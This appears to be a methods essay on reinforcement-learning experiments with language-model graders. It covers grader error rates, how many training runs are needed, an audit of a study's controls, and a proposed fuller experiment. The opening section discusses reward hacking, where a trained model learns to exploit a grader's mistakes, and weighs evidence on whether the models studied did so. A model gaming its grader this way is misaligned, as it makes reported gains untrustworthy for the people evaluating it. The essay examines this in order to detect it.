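A model trained with an unreliable grader can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects widely varying error rates for language models used as graders. One accepted 33.6% of wrong answers in mathematics and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while another accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. As a grader, Qwen2.5-72B accepted answers consisting of a single symbol or a generic opening to a line of reasoning 66.8% of the time on average.

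Yang and colleagues used the same model as the grader for both the rewards and the test. In their check of 200 answers, the grader agreed with people on 92%, and agreement rose from 89% before reinforcement learning to 95% after. If the trained models had learned to fool the grader, agreement should have fallen.

People rejected 80 of the 200 answers, and Qwen accepted none of those 80. The true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as 3.7% (at 95% confidence), or 8% for the 36 rejected answers produced after training, which matter most. This rules out large-scale cheating, but cheating could still account for a few points of the gain. Five other language models also accepted none of the 80, which is somewhat reassuring.

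Experiments with invented facts can mostly avoid the problem, because a program can compare each answer with a complete list of valid ones. Researchers still need to check a sample by hand, since the program can reject a correct name because of a spelling mistake or an extra word.

### How many training runs?

The same training can produce a noticeably different model with a different random seed, which sets things such as the order of the data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling variation that researchers usually report. Sampling more answers from one trained model can't measure the variation between runs.

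*Why2Speak* (2026) ran reinforcement learning three times with each of two rewards and measured how much the model's behavior depended on its reasoning. With a reward for accuracy, the results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a single run could have shown an effect in either direction.

The number of runs needed for each arm depends on the size of the effect. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference between two arms, the usual formula is:

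n ≈ 15.7 σ² / δ²

*What Broke & Why* measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level requires about four runs per arm for a 10-point gain, 16 for a 5-point gain and 99 for a 2-point gain. Detecting a large advantage on syllogisms therefore wouldn't require an enormous experiment, but detecting small differences on strict reversals might.

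### Auditing the main study

The experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues include several of these controls:

| Rival explanation | What they did | What would make the test stronger |
|---|---|---|
| The model knew the facts from pretraining | Invented the categories, relations and properties | A test before knowledge acquisition |
| The model never learned the premises | Measured recall of stated answers | Separate scores for implied facts whose premises the model knows |
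| Training and test facts overlap | Withheld the test questions and built a second structure | Whole trees withheld in the first structure |
| Traces leak test facts | Used different opening phrases for the two structures | A count of test facts in the traces, and a control within each set of facts |
| The model learned a better answer format | Gave it sample questions and an arm with rewards but no trace | A reward for format alone |
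| The reward helps without reasoning | Included arms with rewards but no trace, except for the celebrities | A check for reasoning in the answers, and the same arm for the celebrities |
| The example traces are enough | Had no separate control | An arm that stops after bootstrapping |
| Extra tokens help | Had no separate control | Filler of the same length |
| Extra attempts help | Compared the arms at several numbers of attempts | A comparison at equal numbers of tokens |
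| Finetuning damaged the baseline | Mixed in general training data | Scores on general tests, and the documents in each finetuned model's prompt |
| The grader is unreliable | Used invented facts with known answers | A sample checked by hand |

The most serious gaps are the missing bootstrapping arm and the possible leakage within the first structure. The second structure partly addresses the leakage problem, but it doesn't separate the effects of the example traces from those of the reward, because either could teach a skill that carries over to new facts.

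The paper also doesn't report repeated training runs. Most results appear only in charts, so readers can't calculate exact differences or compare them with the variation found elsewhere.

Outsiders would have trouble repeating the work. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a proprietary model from 2025, its pretraining data is not public, and the paper doesn't point to released code. The paper does include the long instructions for the teacher, which others could reuse. For their work on trivia, Ma and Hewitt released their code, trained weights and evaluation logs, and tested whether their gains were statistically significant. Their test accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs.

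### A complete experiment

An Olmo model would suit a fuller experiment because its developers publish their training data. Testing a second open model from another family would show whether the result generalizes. The documents could describe three sets of trees: practiced, reserved and unfamiliar. Reinforcement learning would use questions about the practiced trees. The reserved trees would have the same structure as the practiced ones but new names, and the unfamiliar trees would have new names, new relations and a different shape. Every arm would learn all the documents during knowledge acquisition.

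The full method would combine knowledge acquisition, bootstrapping and reinforcement learning with a reasoning trace. Three runs per arm would give a first estimate of the variation between runs, but detecting smaller differences between arms would take more runs. The main score would be accuracy on implied facts whose premises the model can recall, and a program would grade the answers.

The explanation under test is that the reward teaches the model to recall premises in its trace and infer the answer from them:

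| Arm or comparison | Data | Measurement | Result that would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method and an arm with rewards but no trace | Reserved trees | Main score | The two arms do equally well |
| Full method and an arm that stops after bootstrapping | Reserved trees | Main score, with a trace in both arms | The reward adds nothing to the examples |
| Full method and arms with random or format-only rewards | Reserved trees | Main score | Either of these rewards brings the same gain |
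| Full method before and after reinforcement learning | All trees | Recall of each premise | Better recall of premises accounts for the whole gain |
| Practiced and reserved trees | Both sets | Gain from reinforcement learning | Most of the gain is missing on the reserved trees |
| Test facts with and without zero weight in the traces | Practiced trees | Main score, and accuracy without a trace | The gain appears only for facts that the traces could leak |
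| Original traces, filler and traces with false premises | Reserved trees | Immediate answers after each kind of trace | Filler works as well, or answers ignore the changed premises |
| One answer with a trace and many direct answers | Reserved trees | Accuracy at equal numbers of tokens | Voting among direct answers does as well |
| Every arm with the documents in the prompt | Reserved trees | Main score, plus general tests | The arms without traces still fail, so their low scores may reflect damage |
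| Reserved and unfamiliar trees | Both sets | Gain from reinforcement learning | The gain disappears on unfamiliar trees, which suggests a narrow routine |
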